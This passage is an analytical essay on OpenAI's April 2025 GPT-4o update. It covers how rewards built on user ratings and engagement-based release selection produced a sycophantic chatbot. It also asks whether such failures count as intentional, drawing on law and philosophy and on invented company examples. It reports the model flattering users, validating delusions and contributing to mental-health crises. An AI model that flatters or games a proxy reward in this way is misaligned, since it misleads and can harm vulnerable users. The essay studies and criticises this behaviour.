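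OpenAI's explanation changed somewhat. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company first wrote that it had tried to make the default personality more intuitive and effective but had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its post of 2 May added the other changes to the explanation. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account: teams at OpenAI examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. These accounts are compatible, since user feedback could have been the largest of several causes. But if the Journal's sources are right, the thumbs signal was added to a process that already relied heavily on users' preferences, which OpenAI did not make clear in either of its accounts.

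### The tests and the decision to release

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful with the best results on intelligence and safety. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company used its newer tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. None of the tests it ran before a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

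OpenAI then gave the remaining candidates to small groups of users in A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of one version, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account is less specific. The company wrote that users who tried the model seemed to like it, and that in A/B tests generally it looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", which could include return visits.

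Picking the most popular of several candidates is a kind of best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with users' reactions as the proxy. OpenAI had just added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, so users' reactions influenced both HH's training and its selection. A test that counted those ratings therefore partly measured whether training had raised the score it was designed to raise. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

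Meta's A/B test of version 12 exposed the problem because engagement, the company's goal, had fallen. HH apparently did well on engagement, and its decline was in how closely it followed the Model Spec. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives measurements from different points in training, so outsiders cannot tell whether HH's answers first got better and then worse, as in over-optimisation strictly defined, or became more flattering from the start.

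The last check before the release was what OpenAI informally calls a vibe check, in which employees spend time with each new model to judge how it behaves. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

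OpenAI wrote in May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", though it acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. It said some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy in the channel but reported only a general unease about tone in the formal review. Still, testers who set up a channel to discuss a problem have identified it more precisely than OpenAI's description suggests. The dated messages might show which account is more accurate, especially if they also showed whether the people who approved the release had read them.

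There is less disagreement about the decision to release the update. OpenAI wrote that it had to choose whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good results elsewhere. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It did not name who made it. Turley was overseeing the update, but the Times did not report that he personally overruled the testers.

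The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the Times investigation, goes further than the investigation itself and describes management as approving the release to prioritise engagement metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that performance metrics outweighed the testers' impressions. Those metrics included which answers users preferred and how often they returned, and a manager could have taken either as evidence that the new version was more useful. The Decoder also mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction, but it quotes only a few words, so the paper is hard to assess.

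An analysis in the newsletter Interconnects argued that OpenAI released the model because it could not measure the signal that would have shown the model was strange. That explains the reassuring test results. But OpenAI could have had such a measure, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own testers had also noticed something wrong without one.

### Five days in April

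OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the company had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality." OpenAI later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's post.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT was lavishing praise on them and calling them geniuses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it even said that a joke proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe" "has potential". The small test groups had liked the same model. Perhaps most testers saw too few answers to notice the pattern, which became obvious once users compared examples in public. The loudest complaints may also have come from atypical users.

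Simon Willison, a developer who follows AI behaviour, told Fortune (2025) that people might make important life decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Changing the prompt can alter a model's behaviour within minutes because it requires no training, but it leaves the trained model unchanged. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The ChatGPT teams met that day in an improvised war room to work out what had gone wrong.

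OpenAI restored a version from late March, which employees called GG. The company described it as having "more balanced responses". But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of those updates. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG may well have been more balanced than HH and still too flattering. If so, the rollback removed the worst of the problem but returned hundreds of millions of people to a model with a milder form of the same fault.

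This also makes it harder to attribute particular harms to the April update. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, and several families have sued. Cases gathered by reporters cannot show how common such crises were or how many would have happened without the chatbot. HH was the default for only a few days, and Altman had received the strange emails a month before its release, so any effect of sycophancy on these users must have come largely from other versions.

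### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This might not have prevented the problem, because thumbs up was not the only misleading signal. Users were also more likely to return daily with HH, so a longer-term measure based on return visits could have favoured it too.

On 2 May OpenAI promised to change its release process. It would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was qualitative. It would also add sycophancy evaluations, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish each update's known limitations. Under these rules the Model Behavior team's unease could have stopped the release of HH. OpenAI also wrote that people were using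 ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been one of its main concerns.

In August, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it did not want to hold people's attention, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. Instead of judging success by time spent or clicks, it cared more about whether users left having done what they came for. It also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." It added that users who found ChatGPT helpful would want to subscribe for the long term.

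That argument is reasonable for a tool whose results people can check. But OpenAI had reason not to rely on it, having recently had to withdraw the version with the better daily return rate. The post did not explain how the company would distinguish useful return visits from dependent ones. On the same day, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, about five months after its researchers published the findings that prompted the idea.

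### GPT-5 and the pressure to grow

OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI said GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. In October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

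OpenAI's safety team then estimated how many people might be at risk. In a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The share showing possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot was 0.15%, equivalent to about 1.2 million people. Such small percentages of users would barely affect an average thumbs-up rate.

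Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported a large backlash when OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5. Some people found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored access to GPT-4o for paying customers. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues, and the company offered a choice of personalities, including a friendly one. It also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, reversing the policy it had adopted after the Replika debate.

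That month, Turley sent an urgent message to all employees declaring a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

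A target like this is ordinary for a consumer product, and employees can meet it by making answers faster or reducing errors. The reported passages contain no instruction to make ChatGPT more flattering. They show that, six months after the company withdrew HH, the head of ChatGPT considered it a commercial problem that a less validating model appealed less to users, and that the company would judge its success partly by daily use.

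In early December Altman went further and declared a "Code Red". Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted to put more resources into improving ChatGPT and would delay other projects, including advertising plans. According to Schechner and colleagues, he called in a memo for "better use of user signals", which they took to mean relying more on data such as one-click feedback rather than professional evaluations. They wrote that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it, since it had substantially raised the number of daily active users on internal dashboards.

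The last point is the reporters' description of Altman's thinking. The phrase they quote from the memo could also fit a more cautious plan, such as filtering out user reactions that reward flattery, or combining reactions with later reports of whether an answer helped. Either way, by December 2025 OpenAI had publicly described how user feedback could favour agreeable answers, and Altman was asking employees to use that feedback more.

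### The end of GPT-4o and the use of feedback since

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers. OpenAI (2026) had announced the retirement two weeks earlier, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Unlike a reward that makes the model warmer with everyone, these settings affect only the users who choose them, but someone who wants flattery when asking for advice can presumably still get more of it.

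Later tests suggest that the newer models are nevertheless safer. According to Digital Trends, researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 performed substantially better than GPT-4o on safety. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. A company can therefore reduce these behaviours while still learning from users, although the studies don't show how OpenAI did it.

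Some of the company's training data now comes from paid reviewers who read real conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article based on leaked documents and prompts, describes this work. The reviewers work out what a user wanted, score ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7 and explain their scores, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese summary of the article. Their guidelines require them to look out for excessive flattery, unsuitable emoji and answers in which the chatbot presents itself as a person with experiences and feelings. One reviewer in North America, who earned more than $50 an hour, said the guidelines changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile.

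If Shapira and colleagues are right that people favour agreement when judging answers to their own prompts, these reviewers should be less inclined to reward it than users are. But they know less about the user's situation and cannot see how the advice turned out. The reports on Project Lily do not state how much weight OpenAI gives these scores relative to users' own reactions.

Personal advice has remained difficult for ChatGPT. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had given it. According to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026), about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, and almost half of these concerned conflicts with other people. OpenAI's model behaviour group had found that the chatbot could inflame users' emotions and that it gave firm answers to questions nobody can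 answer, such as whether a former partner's love would return. It also tended to analyse situations before gathering enough context. A spokeswoman told the Times that OpenAI had worked with mental health experts to create a test of how new versions answer difficult relationship questions.

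## What it would mean for such a failure to be intentional

"Intentional over-optimisation" sounds like a contradiction. Over-optimising means raising a proxy reward until the intended goal suffers, and nobody can try to miss their own goal, because whatever they are trying to achieve is their goal. Gao and colleagues deliberately optimised their models past the point where the gold score peaked, but they did so to measure the decline, so a falling gold score meant that the experiment was working.

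A company could still cause such a failure intentionally in two senses. It may have wanted the result it publicly calls a failure, because its actual goal differs from its stated one. Or it may sincerely hold its stated goal, foresee that a decision will damage that goal, and accept the damage for the sake of something else, such as faster growth.

### One run judged by two goals

Suppose a company called Larkspur runs a chatbot for personal advice and says publicly that the advice should serve its users. It trains the chatbot to get thumbs-up ratings and saves a version at four points along the way.

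| Training steps | Thumbs-up rate | Users who say a month later that the advice helped | Users who return the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 500 | 58% | 56% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 71% | 44% | 40% |

The run went wrong some time after 500 steps if it is judged by the users' goal, which is also the company's stated goal, and the last version gives worse advice than the untrained one. The last version is still the best for daily use, which would have been seven percentage points lower if training had stopped at 500 steps. If Larkspur releases the last version, the figures would be the same whether its managers missed the decline, saw it and accepted it, or never cared about the advice.

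A company that secretly wants engagement can also fail by accident if it over-optimises until engagement itself suffers. Meta did this with version 12 of its character model, though it was open about wanting engagement.

### Four grades of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, a model for American criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, defines four culpable states of mind. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

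In the Code, "intentionally" means purposely. A company that sells a product it is certain will harm people, without wanting to harm them, therefore harms them knowingly but not intentionally.

The Code requires less certainty for knowing a fact than for knowing a result. A person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. Suppose a manager thinks it 80% likely that a new model flatters users, and 80% likely that the flattery will harm them. She probably knows that the model flatters users, but she is only reckless about the harm, because knowing a result requires practical certainty.

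Practical certainty is an awkward standard for a product with millions of users. If ten million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of serious harm, the chance that nobody suffers it is about 1 in 22,000. The company can be practically certain that it will harm someone, but so can any large car manufacturer. Under the Code's definitions, whether the risk was justified matters for recklessness but not for knowledge. A more informative test for a mass product is whether the company knew that one version would harm many more people than another it could have released.

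### Wanting a result and accepting it

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) draws a related distinction between direct and oblique intention. On his account, a person directly intends a consequence if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led them to act. They obliquely intend it if they had it in mind as a likely result, but the prospect of it played no part in moving them to act.

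His example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while they were hunting stags. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway without wishing to kill him, he killed the king intentionally, but only obliquely. If he killed the king out of hatred, he directly intended the death as his ultimate aim. If he did it to rob the body, he also directly intended the death, but as a means.

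Bentham's oblique intention covers more than what the Code calls knowledge. Tyrrel thought he had an even chance of hitting the king, which would make him reckless under the Code. Two people who disagree about whether a company "obliquely intended" some harm may only be using different thresholds.

Because means differ from side effects, the question of whether a failure was intentional can also have different answers for flattery and for the harm it does. If a company makes its model flatter users so that they come back, it directly intends the flattery as a means. If some users then quarrel with their families on the model's advice, the company may intend that harm only obliquely, or not at all if nobody there thought of it.

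### One company at four moments

The grade of fault can change during a single project. In Larkspur's case, the harm is that users make important decisions on bad advice.

In January, Larkspur's engineers choose to add thumbs-up ratings to the reward. None of them asks whether users also give a thumbs up to flattery, although researchers published evidence of this kind of preference years earlier. The engineers are negligent if failing to ask falls far enough below what a reasonable developer would do. If one of them had thought of the risk and written a sound test for it, they might not be at fault even if the test missed the problem.

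In March the team decides how much weight to give the ratings. Reviewers find 8 flattering answers among 200 from a version with a low weight, and 16 among 200 from a version with a high weight. The difference could be due to chance. The product manager realises that the difference may be real, but more people returned to the second version in a trial, so she picks the high weight without asking for a larger sample. She is reckless if the risk was substantial and the benefits did not justify it. If she had picked the high weight because she expected flattery to bring people back, she would have produced the flattery purposely, though she might still have been only reckless about the harm.

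In May, testers show the finished version 50 bad plans, such as leaving a job without savings, and it endorses 30 of them. The head of product reads their report, so he knows that the version flatters users, but he releases it anyway. If he also accepts that some users will act on its praise, he is practically certain of the harm. If he honestly believes that people treat a chatbot's praise as mere politeness, he may be reckless, or only negligent if the belief leaves him unaware of any serious risk.

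In July the support team sends him 40 messages from users who followed the chatbot's advice and regret it. An analysis confirms that such complaints were rare with the old version. He could restore that version in a day, but fewer users would return, so he keeps the new one. From then on he knowingly causes the harm to later users, but not purposely, since he would presumably prefer that they not be harmed.

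In six months, Larkspur has gone from being negligent to being knowingly at fault, although nobody there ever wanted to hurt a user. What the head of product learned in July does not make the engineers' January choice a knowing one. If Larkspur now restores the old version, tests the next one carefully and still misses a new form of flattery, it may be blameless for that failure.

### What people mean by "intentionally"

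Many people would nevertheless say that the head of product harmed those users intentionally. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) tested how people use the word "intentionally" by giving each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman does not care about that either.

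Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he had not helped it intentionally.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant sends soldiers to take a hill and does not care whether this moves them into or out of the enemy's line of fire. When the order put the soldiers in danger, 77% of participants said he had endangered them intentionally. When it rescued them, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave the man in charge an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, and 1.4 for praise when it was good. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional.

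If a company trains a chatbot for return visits and cares about nothing else, and the chatbot harms users but also happens to teach them some Spanish, people might ordinarily say that the company intentionally harmed them, but not that it intentionally taught them Spanish. The Code would class both results as known but not purposed, provided the managers were practically certain of them. Much of the disagreement over whether a company acted "intentionally" could come from this difference in usage, even between people who agree on what the managers knew and wanted.

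*The Knobe Effect* reports that later work has found the same asymmetry across different cases, cultures and ages, but philosophers disagree about what explains it. Knobe warns that people may call a side effect intentional when it is not. In a later reply to his critics Adams and Steadman, he notes that they accept the finding about ordinary language but question what it shows. Lymer and Blomberg, in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action*, object that his interpretation relies on an abstract summary of the chairman's story that differs significantly from what participants read.

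The details of the story matter when applying the result to a real company. The chairman hears that the programme *will* do harm and says he does not care. The 82% figure therefore does not show what people would say about a manager who hears that a model feels slightly off and who says she cares about users.

### A group's beliefs and its members' beliefs

Larkspur's head of product had all the relevant facts by July and made the decision himself. Larger decisions usually involve several people, and a group can reach a position that none of its members holds. Suppose Larkspur has a three-person release committee that must withhold a model if it flatters users and the flattery harms them.

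| Member | Does the model flatter? | Does flattery harm users? | Withhold the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee voted two to one to release the model. Majorities also held that the model flatters and that flattery is harmful. Judging by those votes, the committee knowingly released a harmful model, even though no member knowingly supported releasing one. Ana voted against the release, Ben thought flattery was harmless, and Carla thought the model did not flatter.

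The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has procedures for forming consistent judgements and acting on them. Such a group's attitudes are not simply the majority view of its members on each question. It can also be responsible for what it does if it faces a significant choice, can judge the options and controls its action. Larkspur's committee could make its judgements consistent by voting only on the first two questions and applying its rule to the answers, in which case it would withhold the model. As things stand, there may be no fact about what the committee as a whole believed, although there are facts about what Ana, Ben and Carla believed.

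### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes no single employee of a company has enough information to recognise a danger. Suppose a data scientist at Larkspur knows that the reward favours praise for bad plans, a support worker knows that users act on the praise, and an engineer knows that the weight on user ratings has tripled, but the three have never discussed these facts. American courts have occasionally held that a company in this position knows what its employees know between them. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), a law firm article, says this collective knowledge doctrine appears only sporadically in the case law.

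The best-known case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a single teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all." She also said the bank had acted wilfully if its failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference". The jury convicted the bank.

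On appeal, the bank argued that these instructions allowed the jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their employees, so a company cannot claim innocence just because no single employee knew all the relevant facts. Otherwise, managers could protect a company by keeping every employee only partly informed.

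But the evidence against the bank went beyond scattered pieces of knowledge. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately didn't file a report because the man was "a good customer". The bank had also sent its branches a memo about adding up several transactions made in one day. The jury acquitted the two head tellers of helping the bank break the law, so it is unclear whether the jury convicted the bank for what individuals knew, for what they knew collectively, or for indifference.

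Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* gives an example of how the doctrine could implicate an innocent company. An employee at a tax firm files a return without knowing that it contains false information. A colleague knows, but is off sick that day. If the firm's knowledge is the sum of its employees' knowledge, it has knowingly filed a false return. Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* objects that the law applies the same doctrine to every corporation, although the practical and moral significance of knowledge varies with a company's size and industry.

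A narrower reading of the doctrine requires wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding knowledge that would make one liable. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the Bank of New England case implicitly required wilful blindness, and called the broadest reading "a frightening bedtime story". Elliott replies that this makes little sense if the company is a single mind, because the company would already know what its employees know while also having to avoid knowing it.

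Wilful blindness is easier to apply to a person. If a manager strongly suspects that a new model flatters users, and cancels a test so that nobody can later say she knew, she would count as knowing that it does under the Code's rule about high probability. If she cancels the same test because it would take two weeks and she sees no sign of a problem, she may be negligent, but she is not wilfully blind.

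Elliott suggests asking whether the company had built a system that could collect the information it needed and act on it. This test fits the case of Larkspur's three employees better than adding up what each of them knew. A company whose staff never combined their information has not decided to harm anyone in the way that the head of product did in July. Its managers have failed to find out, which looks like negligence, or recklessness if they knew that complaints were not reaching the people who set the reward. A weakness is that outsiders must judge how good the system should have been. Elliott suggests comparing it with the practice of other firms, but this would help little if the whole industry neglected to test for flattery.

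### Selection without a chooser

A company can also end up with a flattering model even though nobody there chose flattery or had evidence of it. Suppose Larkspur builds five candidate updates every month, tests them on users and releases the one that brings the most people back. The candidates vary randomly in how useful they are and how often they flatter. The share of flattering answers has a standard deviation of one percentage point across candidates, and flattery and usefulness affect return visits equally and independently.

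On average, each winning version raises the share of answers that flatter the user by about 0.8 percentage points. After a year of monthly tests, the share will have risen by about 10 points, perhaps from 5% to 15%. If half the variation in the test results were due to chance, it would still rise by about 7 points. Usefulness improves too. After every meeting, the team could truthfully record that it picked the version users came back to. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through a single round of such selection.

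William Black, a professor whose work Elliott describes, identified businesses whose organisation leads them to commit fraud without any agreement among the people involved. Elliott also cites the economist Dan Davies on the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bank executives set unrealistic profit targets and spent too little on legal and compliance departments. They did not have to tell their traders to conspire. Executives at a chatbot company could similarly end up with a chatbot that flatters users by setting a target for daily users and funding no test for flattery, without ever mentioning flattery.

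One could reply that somebody chose tests that select on return visits, and that once the managers learn this favours flattery, keeping the tests unchanged is also a choice. In Scott Alexander's blog post *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), a commenter named Rob argues more generally that continuing a system with known outcomes means tacitly accepting those outcomes as its real purpose.

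The reply shows that the managers accept the flattery once they learn that the tests select for it. They may have been negligent or blameless before then, but they can no longer call the flattery an accident. This applies only to people who are able to change the tests and have had time to do so. A junior analyst who spots the pattern but cannot get a meeting has not accepted the flattery, and neither have managers who keep the tests running for a month while they add a measure of flattery.

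The alternatives also matter. Without A/B tests, managers would have to rely on their own taste or on a few expert testers, who may know less than users do about what is useful. It is reasonable to keep an imperfect test because everything else seems worse. That decision becomes hard to defend if managers refuse an easy correction, such as rejecting any candidate that flatters more than the current version, because it would slow growth.

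Rob's argument fails at its last step, where it infers purpose from acceptance. New York City knows its buses emit carbon dioxide and keeps running them, but their purpose is still to carry passengers. Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, draws on the Catholic principle of double effect to propose testing whether the people running a system would happily switch to producing the good effect without the bad one. The city surely would. A chatbot company passes this test if it would gladly take the same user return rate without the flattery.

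Passing the test does not settle whether a failure was intentional, because someone can use a means on purpose and still wish for a better one. If Tyrrel had killed the king for his purse, he might have preferred to take it without killing him, but he would still have directly intended the death. Alexander raises a different difficulty with the example of a charity whose staff and donors would happily stop paying the chief executive, while the chief executive would not. Similarly, a chatbot company's safety team might accept a lower return rate to get rid of flattery while its growth team might refuse, in which case the test gives an answer for each team but not for the company as a whole.

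### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics (the study of feedback and control) to organisations, would have started from the company's behaviour. He coined the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does", and thought there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. Quality Digest quotes him as writing that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions".

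The maxim is useful to people outside a company because they can observe what its product does, however executives describe their aims. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting by assuming that an institution's results are exactly what it was designed to produce. If a chatbot company has said for two years that it opposes flattery, but each new model flatters more than the last, outsiders who start from this assumption would examine the company's targets, bonuses and release criteria. The company would also find it harder to blame each episode on a separate mistake.

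Alexander agrees that if a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, people should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. But he objects that the maxim presents this as the only explanation. Systems also fail because the task is hard, because their members want different things, or because somebody is incompetent. For example, a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is still trying to cure all of them.

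He supports this by considering how the hospital would respond to two offers. It would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, but it would refuse a way to bring a rising cure rate back down to two-thirds. Both responses are what we would expect if the hospital wants to cure people, and neither is if it aims at two-thirds. The same test can distinguish a company that wants flattery from one that has failed to remove it, because only the first would resist an easy fix that had no other drawbacks.

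Alexander also complains that people who use the maxim tend to pick a system's worst effect and call it the purpose. A chatbot that flatters its users also corrects code and translates letters. OpenAI released a flattering update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days. The maxim has no rule for deciding which of these is "what the system does".

Some of Alexander's commenters reply that Beer never meant the maxim to be about intentions. They say the analyst treats the organisation as a black box and describes only what goes in and what comes out. Elliott quotes Davies, an admirer of Beer, who wrote that attributing motivation to a corporation means making assumptions about the inside of the box, "the original intellectual sin of cybernetic analysis." On this reading, the maxim cannot prove that a company secretly wanted its model to flatter, because the method behind it deliberately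 leaves motives out.

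## Which evidence separates an accident from a choice

Suppose a company releases a more flattering chatbot, people use it more, and some of them come to harm. The company may have foreseen the harm and accepted it for the sake of growth, or it may have taken the extra use as a sign that the chatbot had improved. We would expect the same outcome in either case, so it is poor evidence of what anybody at the company knew.

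### How much a finding should change our minds

In an invented example, an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%, that the company knowingly accepted the harm rather than causing it by accident, which here includes carelessness. She updates these odds using Bayes' rule. For each new finding, she estimates how likely it would be under each explanation, then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the first estimate to the second.

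| Finding | Probability if a knowing choice | Probability if an accident | Ratio | Probability of a knowing choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| Use rose after the release | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| A manager's document forecasts the harm and accepts it | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 73% |

The numbers are illustrative. The rise in use is very weak evidence of a choice because it is almost as likely after an accident. The document is strong evidence because an innocent company would rarely have one. The probability is 0.05 rather than zero because some documents look worse than they are, such as a draft that nobody approved.

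If the investigator searched all the company's files and found no such document, the probability would fall only from 21% to 12%, because she assumed that half of the companies that knowingly choose harm never write it down. If she had no access to the files, the lack of a document would not change the probability.

A vague warning from an employee is much weaker evidence than the document, because in a large company somebody has probably warned about almost every risk. If such a warning would be present in 90% of knowing choices and 60% of accidents, finding one raises the probability of a knowing choice from 21% to 28%.

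Investigators can also count the same evidence twice. If two newspapers describe the document and an investigator treats their reports as separate findings, her estimate will be 96% instead of 73%. People who start from different odds can also reasonably disagree after seeing the same evidence. Someone who began at 1 to 1 would reach 91% after the same two findings.

### What the company rewarded

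The signals in the reward and their weights are the most direct record of what a company trained its model to do. A weight on predicted return visits would show that the engineers wanted people to come back, whatever the company said in public, but not that they expected the model to achieve this by flattery.

The weights on reward signals can mislead unless one also knows how much each signal varies. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.75 and thumbs up has a weight of 0.25. If two answers typically differ by 0.2 points in accuracy and 1 point in thumbs up, accuracy changes the total by 0.15 and thumbs up changes it by 0.25, so thumbs up usually decides which answer scores higher. A company can also leave engagement out of the reward and select for it later by releasing whichever candidate model brings the most people back.

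Outsiders normally learn only what a company chooses to publish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router that chooses which model answers a question. The router learns from how often users switch models, which responses they prefer and measured correctness. The correctness signal could limit the influence of users' preferences, but outsiders cannot tell how much without knowing how the signals are weighted.

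An ablation, in which engineers retrain the model without one signal and compare the results, can show which signal caused the flattery. But when causes interact, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In the earlier invented example of two changes to a reward, flattery reached 73% with both changes, 12% with only the thumbs signal and 5% with only the other change. Removing the thumbs signal would cut flattery by 68 points and removing the other change would cut it by 61, so each would look responsible for most of it. An ablation also shows what the company knew only if the company ran it before the release. Outsiders would need the company's data and a lot of computing power to run one.

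Release criteria and staff targets show what the company wanted from the finished product. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, an essay on the New York Times investigation of OpenAI, points out that people still have to decide how to weigh metrics against one another. Growth targets are weak evidence because nearly every consumer company has them. OpenAI, for example, wanted ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and missed the target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). A manager's bonus would be stronger evidence if it depended on daily use and did not shrink when a model failed a test for flattery. Such details usually reach the public through employees or legal demands.

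### What people knew and could have done

A dated warning can show that someone knew of a risk, but its value as evidence depends on how specific it was and whether it reached the people making the decision. Their reply is often more informative than the warning. "We tested for that and found nothing" suggests an honest mistake, while "we know, but we need the growth this quarter" suggests a choice. If they didn't reply, they may have been indifferent or may not have read the warning.

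Warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight because reporters look for one that came true and overlook the many that didn't. A lack of written warnings is also weak evidence that nobody was concerned, since some companies discourage employees from putting concerns in writing. Former employees can describe a warning years later, but investigators need the original messages to establish its date and wording.

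Evidence that a company declined an easy remedy can be even stronger. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former senior technologists at US federal agencies, lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy, one from Anthropic and one published with the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues. A developer could have run either without having to write its own. The availability of these tests makes it harder to excuse running none, but doesn't show that anyone considered them and rejected them.

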